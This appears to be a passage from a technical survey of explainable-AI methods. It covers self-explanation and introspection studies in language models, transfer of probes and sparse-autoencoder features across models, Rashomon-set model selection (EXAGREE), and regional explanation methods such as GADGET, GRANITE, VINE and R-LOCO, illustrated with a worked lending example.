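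I think the evidence clearly supports the claim of greater faithfulness only for tree models. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values without sampling error, although someone still has to choose which version to calculate. For image networks, explainers that use the model's internals are reliably faster. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 670 for RISE, 1,488 for LIME and about 11,000 for occlusion. Any gain in faithfulness depends on the method and on whether the network fits the method's assumptions. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have no model-agnostic equivalent to compare them with, so their faithfulness has to be tested by changing features inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

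## Whether explanations carry over from one model to another

The claim that an explanation method generalises across models can mean three things. The first is that the same procedure runs on another model, which is the portability we have discussed so far. If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, marginal SHAP will still return four numbers for our applicant. The second is that an explainer trained on one model stays accurate on another. This applies only to explainers that learn from examples, such as a language model trained to describe what a network's features respond to. The third is that an explanation found for one model is true of another. "Savings contributed 4 points" is true of the lender's formula but could easily be false of the neural network.

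A procedure that runs on two models may still give explanations of them that disagree. The other two claims need separate evidence.

### Training one language model to explain another

A language model will explain its answers if we ask, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to fix this with training. They used existing interpretability methods to collect answers to questions about a target model, then trained an explainer model to predict those answers. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model. They used three types of explanation:

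- A feature description states what kind of text activates a given direction in the target's activations. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explainer receives the direction itself, inserted into its prompt as if it were a word.
- Activation patching replaces one of the target's activations with the activation from a different prompt. For example, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" with an activation taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer will change, and to what.
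- Input ablation removes part of the prompt. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts what it would answer without the hint.

The "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations will be more accurate than other models trained to explain them.

| Type of explanation | Target | Score when it explains itself | Score of other explainers |
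|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 77, Llama-3-8B 77, Llama-3.1-70B 74, Qwen3-8B 70 |
| Feature description | Gemma-2-9B | 43 | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 57, Llama-3.1-8B 34 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64 | Llama-3.1-8B 54 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | Qwen3-8B 42 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83 | Llama-3.1-8B 58 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | Qwen3-8B 57 |

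For feature descriptions, the score is an average rating out of 100 from a language model that compared each description with an existing label. For the other two types, it is the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

Every target model explained itself better than a model from another family did. Llama-3.1-70B was slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B at describing the smaller model's features, even though it is almost nine times as large and more capable. Training was essential, since Qwen3-8B got only 5% of the patching questions and 9% of the hint questions about itself exactly right before it was trained.

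Models also needed fewer examples to learn about themselves. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores across the measures, while Qwen3-8B reached 24–66% of its own. Llama's results were then comparable to a simple baseline that had all the training data and copied the label of the most similar known feature. This is useful because labelling features is expensive. The labels are also unreliable. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the lowest-rated descriptions and attributed about 44% of the failures to poor labels and about 28% to the explainer's mistakes.

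### Is it self-knowledge or similarity?

The table does not support the hypothesis in its strict form. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma described the base model much better than the base model described itself. How well an explainer works seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. On one measure, the similarity to Llama-3.1-8B was 97% for Llama-3-8B but 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but its score rose to 74 when Li and colleagues added a layer trained in advance to translate the small model's activations into the larger model's.

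*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this pattern follows from the architecture. A model already works in its own representation space, whereas any other model has to learn a translation first. The advantage is real, but it is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

This accounts well for the feature descriptions. It accounts less well for Qwen's 25-point lead over Llama on input ablation, where the explainer receives only text and has no activations to translate. A simpler reason for that lead may be that a copy of Qwen has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes, so it can often work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself.

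The advantage also disappeared in a broader test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, using about 24,000 examples for each target model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

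These are essentially the same two models that Li and colleagues used, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a wider range of behaviour requires more training data before it appears.

### Self-explanations without special training

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that 18 models give without any extra training. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

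(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers swapped each explanation for one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from models having access to their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce them, also had a 1.7-point advantage.

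The difference is consistent but small. The swapped explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the originals, so a model with no access to the one being explained could supply most of what the predictors learned. The remaining benefit may not require introspection either. A model that gives cholesterol a lot of weight will tend to mention it when explaining a diagnosis and to rely on it for the next patient. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the self-explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

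Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reported a negative result in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which studied sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) had reported that a model could sometimes state its own temperature correctly, and counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. Under Song and colleagues' stricter definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever is not introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

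Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

This is good evidence against the lightweight definition but weak evidence about self-knowledge in general. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores for the next word, so the network has no internal access to it. The model can only infer the temperature from the text it has produced, which any other model can also read. Li and colleagues, by contrast, asked about things the network does compute.

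*Masked by Consensus* (2026) helps to explain why the results vary so much. It predicted whether a model's answers were correct using probes, which are simple classifiers trained here on the activations of either that model or a different one. Over whole test sets, the model's own activations had little or no advantage. On questions where the models disagreed, its own activations had an advantage in all nine comparisons for factual tasks, but no advantage in mathematics. Plausibly, any capable model's activations can indicate that a question is hard, but only the model's own can indicate whether it knows a particular fact.

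Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model sometimes noticed. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

### Moving a finished tool to a new model

Li and colleagues trained a new explainer for every pair of models, so their experiments don't show whether a finished explainer would work on a new target. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, tested this more directly. They built a shared space for the activations of four small language models. Each model has a pair of adapters that translate its activations into the space and back. They then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapters on ordinary unlabelled text.

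Probes trained on the first four models worked on OLMo without changes. The probes detected properties such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment, and their average score was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weakest result was for bias, which scored 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on each of the other four models, so a high average can hide a probe that has become noticeably less reliable.

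Kim and colleagues chose their models with a screening test. For each candidate, they fitted a linear map from its activations to those of a reference model, then measured how often the mapped activations identified the matching text among 4,096 options. The success rate was at least 90% for the models they kept and at most 5% for those they rejected, and no model fell in between. So a trained tool can be moved between some models with very little loss, but for others this kind of translation fails almost completely. The test takes little compute and needs no labels, so it is sensible to run it before reusing an existing probe on another model.

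### Whether the same features appear in different networks

If two networks learned the same features, a description of a feature in one would also be true of the other. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features or algorithms. In the weak version, networks develop similar algorithms but may encode them differently, while in the strong version their internal representations also converge. Recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak version. For example, the sparse model's circuit for counting brackets, described earlier, correctly predicted a mistake that dense models also made. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

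Before comparing two networks, we should check how often the features of a single network recur when we extract them twice. To do this, researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same network with different random starting values (seeds). Each feature has a direction in the network's activation space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes a common method that pairs the features one to one to maximise their total similarity, then calculates the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

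*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds and that longer training increases the overlap. Earlier work on GPT-2 reported that over 90% of features were shared, but it used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how often features recur between two autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and amounts of training. It counted a feature as recurring if the other autoencoder had any feature whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.9. With a dictionary of 16,384 features and about 200 million training activations, 20% of the features recurred. With 2,048 features and half as much training, 31% did. When the autoencoders instead trained repeatedly on a sample of about 12,000 activations, almost none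 recurred at either dictionary size. An overlap figure therefore means little unless we know how large the dictionary was and how long it trained.

Autoencoders with low overlap can still have found something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 seeds and found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned were reproducible. For example, suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.8, so the overlap at a threshold of 0.9 is zero. Yet both pairs span the same plane, which is a property of the network, while the choice of directions within it depends on the autoencoder.

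Comparing networks through separately trained dictionaries can mislead, because the dictionaries may differ even where the networks don't. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided this problem by training one dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature has to stand for the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. Correlations between models were also 1.8 times as high for its features as for the best-matching features of separate dictionaries.

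Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features. Ognev and colleagues reduced this concern by testing each model alone, so the others could not influence which features it used. They also found that descriptions written for the shared features worked about as well as those written for separate dictionaries, although this comparison covered only features with a clear description. They claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these four models. Still, a researcher who wants explanations to apply to several models should train one dictionary on all of them from the start, because matching separate dictionaries afterwards recovers much less.

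### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Models trained on the same data for the same task can also have different explanations, even if they are equally accurate. Consider again the lender who wants to predict the profit on a loan, with a noise variance of 180. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Expected squared error | Our applicant's score | SHAP for home ownership | SHAP for savings |
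|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4 | 180 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3·x1·x2 + 2.5·x4 | 180.5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 3·x1·x2 + 3·x3 | 184 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The errors differ by about 2%, so all three models belong to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is 5%. The first two even give our applicant the same score. But each attribution is faithful only to its own model. An explanation of one good model therefore shows how that model works, but not which features every good model must use.

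Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EXAGREE*, see this disagreement as an opportunity. If many models are equally accurate, we can choose the one whose explanation best fits the needs of a stakeholder (someone with an interest in the model, such as a doctor, loan officer or regulator). The stakeholder ranks the features by how important they should be. An explanation's plausibility is the rank correlation between its ordering of the features and the stakeholder's, which is 1 if they are identical. If the model's true ordering differs from the stakeholder's, no explanation of that model can be both perfectly faithful and perfectly plausible, so EXAGREE selects a different model.

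EXAGREE starts with one trained model and generates variants by placing a small adjustable layer in front of it, keeping those whose loss is at most 5% higher than the original's. For each variant, it measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are scrambled. It then trains a neural network to predict these importances from the layer's settings, and uses the network to search for the settings whose feature ranking comes closest to the stakeholder's. The search may fail, for example if a stakeholder wants home ownership to matter more than savings but the opposite holds in every good model.

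The paper reports that EXAGREE improved plausibility by up to 0.43 on six datasets. But this is an average improvement over four baselines, one of which ranks the features at random. If we compare the selected model with the original, using the same measure of importance for both, the gains range from 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers also used the feature ranking of a logistic regression model in place of a human stakeholder's, and they acknowledge that EXAGREE still needs testing on people.

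Their results on faithfulness are harder to accept because they compared the explanation of the newly selected model with the weights of the original one. A high score shows that the new explanation resembles the original model, but it does not measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model the stakeholder would use.

A more basic objection is that EXAGREE selects for explanations that please people. In the paper's demonstration, a user says which features should matter and learns that the current model's plausibility is 0.49. The user is unhappy, so the system finds another model with a plausibility of 0.52, without anyone checking whether the user's beliefs are correct.

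EXAGREE switches to a model that works differently, rather than attaching a nicer explanation to the same one. When two models fit the data equally well, outside knowledge is a reasonable way to choose between them. A doctor would be right to prefer a pneumonia model that doesn't treat asthma as protective. But the method works just as well for a loan officer who is wrong about what makes a borrower reliable, and the resulting explanation will reinforce that mistake.

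It could also help a lender mislead a regulator. If the regulator objects to the use of home ownership, the lender can switch to the second model in our table, where ownership contributes nothing. But the weight on savings rises from 2 to 2.5, because savings now partly stand in for ownership, and the gap between the average scores of homeowners and tenants falls only from 6 points to 5. A lender who chooses a model this way should at least disclose how much the attributions vary among the alternatives. For our applicant, home ownership contributes from 0 to 3 points and savings from 0 to 5.

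## Explaining one prediction, a region of cases or the whole model

Two explanations of the same model can differ and both be correct. Marginal SHAP assigns 1.5 points to our applicant's loan size, yet a standard plot of how the lender's formula responds to loan size is a flat line at zero. The SHAP value describes one applicant, while the plot shows an average over all applicants. They differ because the effect of loan size depends on the guarantor.

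### Averaging the explanations of single cases

The simplest way to get a global explanation is to explain many single predictions and average the results. For the lender's formula, each feature's positive and negative SHAP values cancel to zero when averaged, so analysts average the absolute values instead. This gives about 1.2 for loan size, 1.2 for the guarantor, 1.0 for home ownership and 2.3 for savings.

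These averages don't show the direction of each effect. Larger loans raise some applicants' scores and lower others', but a reader can't tell this from "1.2" alone. The averages also don't show that loan size and guarantor matter only in combination. The formula 1.5·x1 + 1.2·x2 + x3 + 2·x4 has no interaction, yet it gives the same four averages to one decimal place.

A SHAP dependence plot keeps more of the information by showing each case as a point, with the feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other. For loan size, the points form a cross, with a slope of 1.5 for applicants with a guarantor and −1.5 for those without. Colouring the points by guarantor would explain the cross. When a feature interacts with several others, the points form a cloud, and colouring by any one of them does not explain the pattern.

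### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value v in every case, runs the model and averages the predictions:

PDj(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, the other features of case i)

The sum runs over all n cases. If we set every loan size to v, applicants with a guarantor get 3v points from the first term of the formula and the others get −3v. These cancel, so the curve is zero for every v.

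If we skip the averaging and draw a separate line for each case, we get individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. For loan size, half of them rise with a slope of 3 and half fall with a slope of −3. The partial dependence curve is their average, and it matches none of them.

Partial dependence also has the problem of unrealistic inputs that we met with marginal SHAP, since it gives savings of 2 to every tenant. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by making only small changes to real cases. The method cuts the range of a feature into intervals with edges z0, z1, z2 and so on. For the nk cases in interval k, it moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper one, averages the change in the prediction, and adds up these averages from left to right:

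ALEj(v) = Σk (1/nk) · Σi [ f(zk, others of i) − f(zk−1, others of i) ]

The outer sum stops at the interval that contains v, and the last step shifts the curve so that it averages zero. For savings, the curve has a slope of 2 and gives our applicant 4 points. For loan size, the changes of +3 and −3 per unit cancel within every interval, so this curve is flat too. ALE avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs, but it still averages over the interaction.

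Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call this loss of information "aggregation bias" in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. They warn that if a model has learned to treat some groups unfairly, averaging can hide this in a global plot even though local explanations would show it.

### Main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA makes it possible to say exactly when local and global explanations must differ. It writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus interaction terms for pairs, triples and larger sets:

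f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + … + f12…d(x)

The name comes from the analysis of variance, although this is a way of rewriting a function and not the familiar test for differences between group averages. To find the terms, let FS(x) be the average prediction when we fix the features in a set S and average over the others. The term for S is whatever the smaller sets have not already accounted for:

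fS(x) = FS(x) − Σ fT(x), summed over all smaller sets T inside S, including the empty set

For the lender, the constant is 0. Fixing only the loan size gives an average of 0, and so does fixing only the guarantor, so neither has a main effect. Fixing both gives an average of 3·x1·x2, which is all interaction because the constant and both main effects are 0. Home ownership and savings have the main effects x3 and 2·x4.

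The decomposition depends on the data as well as the model. If the average loan size were 1 instead of 0, the same formula would give the guarantor a main effect of 3·x2.

When the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the model. In the lender's model, home ownership and savings are correlated, so the terms add up to only 18 of the 22 units of variance. The interaction accounts for 9 units, savings for 8 and home ownership for 1. The remaining 4 come from the correlation and cannot be attributed to either feature alone.

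A feature's partial dependence curve is its main effect, apart from a constant. A centred ICE curve is the main effect plus every interaction that involves the feature, with the other features fixed at that case's values. The two curves match for every case only if the feature has no interactions. Otherwise the global curve must be wrong about some cases, even if we calculate it exactly.

### Three ways to count an interaction

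Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use this decomposition to explain why different explainers disagree about the same model. They write the attribution to feature i as

φ(i) = Δ(i) + Σ wS · Δ(S)

where Δ(i) is the effect of the feature alone, and the sum runs over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature. Δ(S) is the pure interaction of that set. The weight wS is 0 for explainers that ignore interactions, such as partial dependence. It is 1/|S| for SHAP, which shares each interaction equally among its |S| features. It is 1 for explainers that count interactions in full, such as ICE curves and methods that remove one feature while keeping the rest.

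Here is what each choice gives for our applicant, and for the average size of the effect over all applicants:

| Feature | Applicant: ignored / shared / in full | Average size: ignored / shared / in full |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | 0 / 1.5 / 3 | 0 / 1.2 / 2.4 |
| Guarantor | 0 / 1.5 / 3 | 0 / 1.2 / 2.4 |
| Home ownership | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Savings | 4 / 4 / 4 | 2.3 / 2.3 / 2.3 |
| Sum | 5 / 8 / 11 | |

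Only the shared version adds up to the applicant's score of 8. The choice also changes the global ranking. Savings come first when we ignore or share the interaction, but loan size and guarantor rank slightly higher when we count it in full.

The other source of disagreement is the choice between marginal and conditional averaging. Suppose we know only that the applicant has savings of 2. Marginal averaging assigns 4 points to savings. Conditional averaging assigns about 4.96, because someone with savings of 2 has a 98% chance of owning a home, and this adds 0.96 to the expected score.

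Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement in these terms. They compare only explanations of the same kind, so they never set a local explanation against a global one, or a single feature against a group. Two such explanations disagree if they differ because of how they average over missing features or how they count interactions. Their first theorem covers explainers that average in the same way. The difference between the two attributions is then

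φ1(i) − φ2(i) = Σ (w1S − w2S) · Δ(S)

with the sum again over sets of two or more features. Main effects drop out entirely. For our applicant's loan size, counting in full and sharing differ by (1 − 1/2)·3 = 1.5. If we could find a group of applicants among whom the interactions vanish, all three ways of counting would agree.

### Finding the regions

The lender's formula is 3·x1 + x3 + 2·x4 for applicants with a guarantor and −3·x1 + x3 + 2·x4 for the others, and neither formula has an interaction. A regional explanation describes such groups separately. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) introduced this category for explanations that identify a group of cases the model treats alike, describe the group's shared behaviour, or do both.

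VINE presents each regional curve as an exception to the partial dependence curve. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. It draws an ICE curve for every case and clusters the curves by their slopes.
2. For each cluster, it finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates its members from all other cases. This becomes the cluster's label.
3. It merges clusters whose labels are nearly the same.
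4. It plots the average curve of each cluster next to the partial dependence curve.

On a dataset of hourly bike rentals, the average curve for the hour of day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE showed that these peaks are much weaker on weekends and holidays. It also showed that warm winter days bring a particularly large rise in rentals. A company looking only at the average temperature curve might miss this when deciding how many bikes to keep out in winter.

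The labels are approximate, because VINE forms the clusters first and looks for a description afterwards. A case may fit two labels or none. VINE's curves can also describe impossible cases. One showed low rentals on spring days between July and December, because ICE curves change the month but not the season.

For the lender, VINE would separate the rising and falling curves for loan size and label them correctly by guarantor. It would do less well on the guarantor's own effect, because the slopes of those curves, 3·x1, vary continuously and there is no natural number of clusters.

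GADGET, the method of Herbinger and colleagues from 2023, searches for the questions directly, so every case belongs to exactly one region with an exact description. It starts with a local effect for every case, which can be a centred ICE curve, the small differences that ALE uses, or a SHAP value. It then measures how much these effects vary within a region A:

Lj(A, v) = Σ [ hj(v, i) − average of hj(v) in A ]²

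Here hj(v, i) is the effect on case i of setting feature j to v, and the sum runs over the cases in A. A main effect is the same for every case, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only interactions. GADGET sums this quantity over a grid of values and all features of interest. Like CART, it then grows a tree greedily, each time choosing the split that leaves the smallest total. It stops when the tree reaches a set depth, a region has too few cases, or a further split gains too little.

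If we run GADGET on the lender's formula with ICE curves, splitting by guarantor leaves none of the variation. Splitting at the average loan size leaves about 27% of it, and splitting by home ownership or savings leaves all of it. GADGET therefore splits by guarantor and stops.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will reduce the variation to zero, provided that GADGET can split on every feature involved in an interaction. The theorem does not limit how many splits this takes.

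### Splitting until explainers agree

GRANITE grows a similar tree but lets the user choose two explainers, and looks for regions where they agree. Its measure of disagreement in a region Ω is

R(Ω) = E[ Σi ℓ( φ1(i) − φ2(i) ) ]

where the expectation is over the cases in Ω and ℓ is, for example, the square. It recalculates both explanations inside each region, using only that region's cases for the averaging. It also charges a small penalty for every region and removes splits that don't reduce the disagreement enough to justify it.

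The choice of explainers determines what the splits remove. GRANITE splits the lender's applicants by guarantor if the two explainers differ in how they count interactions, and by home ownership if they differ in whether they use marginal or conditional averaging. VINE and GADGET are special cases of the version based on interactions, except in how they search for regions.

Our applicant has a guarantor and owns a home. Within the region of such applicants, every explainer in the comparison gives 3 points to loan size, 2 to savings and none to the other two features. Adding these points to the region's average score of 3 still gives a total of 8. But the explainers agree partly because the question has changed. Savings get 2 points instead of 4 because the comparison is now with other homeowners. The guarantor gets none because everyone in the region has one, although losing the guarantor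 would still lower the applicant's score by 6 points.

The same thing happened on the bike data. One importance measure, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much worse the model's predictions become, ranked "working day" second of ten features. A conditional version, which shuffles values only among similar cases, gave it no importance, because the day of the week and the holiday column already determine whether a day is a working day. Inside GRANITE's regions, both measures gave it zero. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters because GRANITE used it to define the regions, so a reader has to treat the rule that defines a region as part of the explanation.

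Explainers also agree trivially if a region is small enough. In a region with one applicant, there are no other applicants to average over, so every explainer gives every feature zero. GRANITE's default minimum of 20 cases per region prevents this extreme, but low disagreement alone can't show that a region is informative.

### Grouping cases by what the model needs

*Regional Explanations* describes R-LOCO, which builds on leave-one-covariate-out importance (a covariate is a feature). R-LOCO trains one model on all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. For every case, it records how much the error grows when each feature is left out. It then clusters cases with similar error increases and averages the increases for each feature within each cluster. It gives a new case the averages of the cluster whose members are closest to it.

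R-LOCO was designed to address a weakness of SHAP and LIME. Suppose a model returns x1 + x2 when x6 is at most 0, and x3 + x4 otherwise. For a case with x6 below 0, SHAP can still credit x3 and x4, because it averages over different orders of revealing the features, including some in which x6 is not yet known. In 50 runs on this model, R-LOCO's top-ranked features were the ones in the active formula 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. On a harder model with several interactions, R-LOCO scored 67%, while LIME and SHAP each scored 44%.

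The scoring assumes that a good local explanation names the features of the active formula and nothing else. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know which formula applies, but SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction. The scoring also leaves out x6, although x6 determines which formula the model uses.

R-LOCO fails on the lender's formula. Without either the loan size or the guarantor, the best prediction is off by 3·x1·x2. The squared error is 9·x1² in both cases, so the clustering can't separate loans with a guarantor from loans without one. The paper acknowledges this problem for a model of the same form and suggests adding the signed difference to each list. This doesn't help the lender, because the signed difference is 3 both for a large loan with a guarantor (x1 = 1, x2 = 1) and for a small loan without one (x1 = −1, x2 = −1). The two groups still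 produce the same lists, although loan size has opposite effects in them.

The evidence from real data is more favourable to R-LOCO. On a diabetes dataset, masking the features that R-LOCO ranked highest damaged an XGBoost model's predictions more than masking those chosen by any competing method. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but beyond those a tree method that looks for agreement between explainers was slightly better.

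### How many regions a reader has to inspect

Herbinger and colleagues measured how quickly disagreement falls as GRANITE makes more regions. They trained three types of model on the bike data, found the regions on training cases and measured the disagreement on test cases. The table gives the disagreement that remained, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions. The last column gives the number of curves a reader would have to read if each region had one curve per feature.

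| Regions, at most | ICE against partial dependence | Conditional against marginal curves | Curves for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 26–30% | 36–37% | 20 |
| 4 | 10–12% | 15–18% | 40 |
| 8 | 3–4% | 11–16% | 80 |

The first split, into two regions, removes about 70% of the disagreement over interactions and adds ten curves. Going from four regions to eight removes another 7 or 8 percentage points and can add 40 curves. The two columns come from different sets of regions, so someone who wants both kinds of agreement may need more splits than the table shows.

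The bike data suit these methods because the model behaves very differently on working days and other days. A simulated robot arm with eight joint angles was much harder. GRANITE divided it into eight regions, which gives 64 curves, and Herbinger and colleagues concede that this "quickly becomes overwhelming". They then allowed interactions between pairs of angles and looked only for regions without interactions among three or more, which reduced the number of regions to four. But a full account would need up to 36 plots for each region, one for each of the eight angles and 28 pairs, or 144 in total. In two of the four regions, explainers still gave very different results for one of the pairs.

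Smooth interactions are the main difficulty. Suppose x2 in the lender's formula were the guarantor's credit rating, spread evenly between −1 and +1. The slope for loan size would then vary smoothly from −3 to +3. Dividing the ratings into K equal regions leaves 1/K² of the variance in that slope, so ten regions are needed to remove 99% of it. The original formula, which has a single product, would be far easier to read than ten regional versions.

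One way to limit the number of plots is to split only the features that need it. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that does this. For a neural network trained on the bike data, one curve for each of 11 features reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. The package then used regional curves for the hour and the temperature, which raised the figure to 90.2%, with almost all of the gain coming from the hour. It rejected separate splits for the year and for working days because the split for the hour had already captured the same interactions.

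This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, and it shows the reader how much the plots leave out. Gkolemis and colleagues overstate the result when they say that someone who studies the plots understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour. The figure measures how well the curves, added together, reproduce the model's predictions, not how much a person understands. Splitting features separately also means that the reader has to keep track of different regions for the hour and for temperature. GADGET avoids this by using the same regions for all the features of interest.

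Most users never see regional curves. In a comparison that Gkolemis and colleagues last checked in July 2026, popular libraries such as scikit-learn and InterpretML offered global partial dependence plots but no regional ones.

### Whether the same splits come back

Regions are useful only if they describe the model rather than an accident of the sample. Herbinger and colleagues tested this for GADGET on simulated data where they knew the right answer. In one experiment, the effect of x1 changed sign with x3, much as the effect of loan size does with the guarantor. They ran the experiment 30 times, with new data and a newly trained model each time. When the correlation between x1 and x3 was 0.7 or less, GADGET always split on x3 first. At 0.9, with a neural network, it did so in every run using ALE, in 97% of runs using SHAP and in only 70% using ICE curves. ICE curves include predictions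 for combinations of x1 and x3 that are almost absent from the training data, where the network's predictions are erratic.

A second experiment had a more complicated structure with exactly five regions. The number that GADGET found varied a good deal:

| Local effect | XGBoost: median (range) | Random forest: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curves | 5 (2–7) | 5 (2–11) |
| ALE | 7 (3–15) | 9 (3–16) |
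| SHAP, recalculated after each split | 5 (2–8) | 5 (3–12) |
| SHAP, calculated once | 2 (2–7) | 2 (2–11) |

ALE was the most reliable choice in the first experiment but tended to produce too many regions here. SHAP values need to be recalculated inside each new region because SHAP divides an interaction among all its features, so each feature's share is small when many features interact. Without recalculation, GADGET usually stopped after the first split.

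Correlated features can also make GADGET split on the wrong feature. In another simulation, x1 interacted with x2, and x3 was a noisy copy of x2 that was not part of the interaction. GADGET split on x3 in some runs, and occasionally on a feature that had no influence at all. Herbinger and colleagues reduce this risk with a screening step called PINT. It shuffles the target values, retrains the model many times and records how much the local effects vary when there is nothing to learn. GADGET then considers only features whose effects vary more than this in the original model. With PINT, GADGET split only on x1 and x2, and the trees were shallower.

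These experiments can't distinguish unstable splitting from real differences between the models, because each run used new data and a new model. The GRANITE results above are averages over five random seeds, and they show how much disagreement remained but not whether the splits were the same each time. Two different sets of regions could reduce disagreement equally well and still give the same applicant different explanations.

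On the bike data, VINE and GRANITE, applied to boosted trees, and Effector, applied to a neural network, all found that the hour has a different effect on working days, which gives some reason to trust that first split. Their finer splits differ. GRANITE separates out the early morning, while Effector divides working days by year and other days by temperature. Anyone relying on the finer regions should repeat the search on several samples of cases, with the model unchanged, and keep only the splits that recur.

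## The units an explanation is written in: pixels, words, concepts, circuits

Explanations that cover the same cases can still use units of different sizes. For a standard input photograph of 50,176 pixels, Grad-CAM produces only 49 heat values when applied to ResNet-50. An explanation of a language model can refer to tokens or sentences in the prompt, or to single weights or whole circuits inside the model. Someone usually chooses the unit before running the explainer, and that choice limits what the explainer can find.

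### Pixels and segments, words and sentences

LIME usually explains a photograph by hiding superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how well this works on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME on a ResNet-50 classifier and divided the pages using either standard superpixel methods (Quickshift and SLIC) or the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, with or without a grid over the rest of the page.

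| Pieces | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
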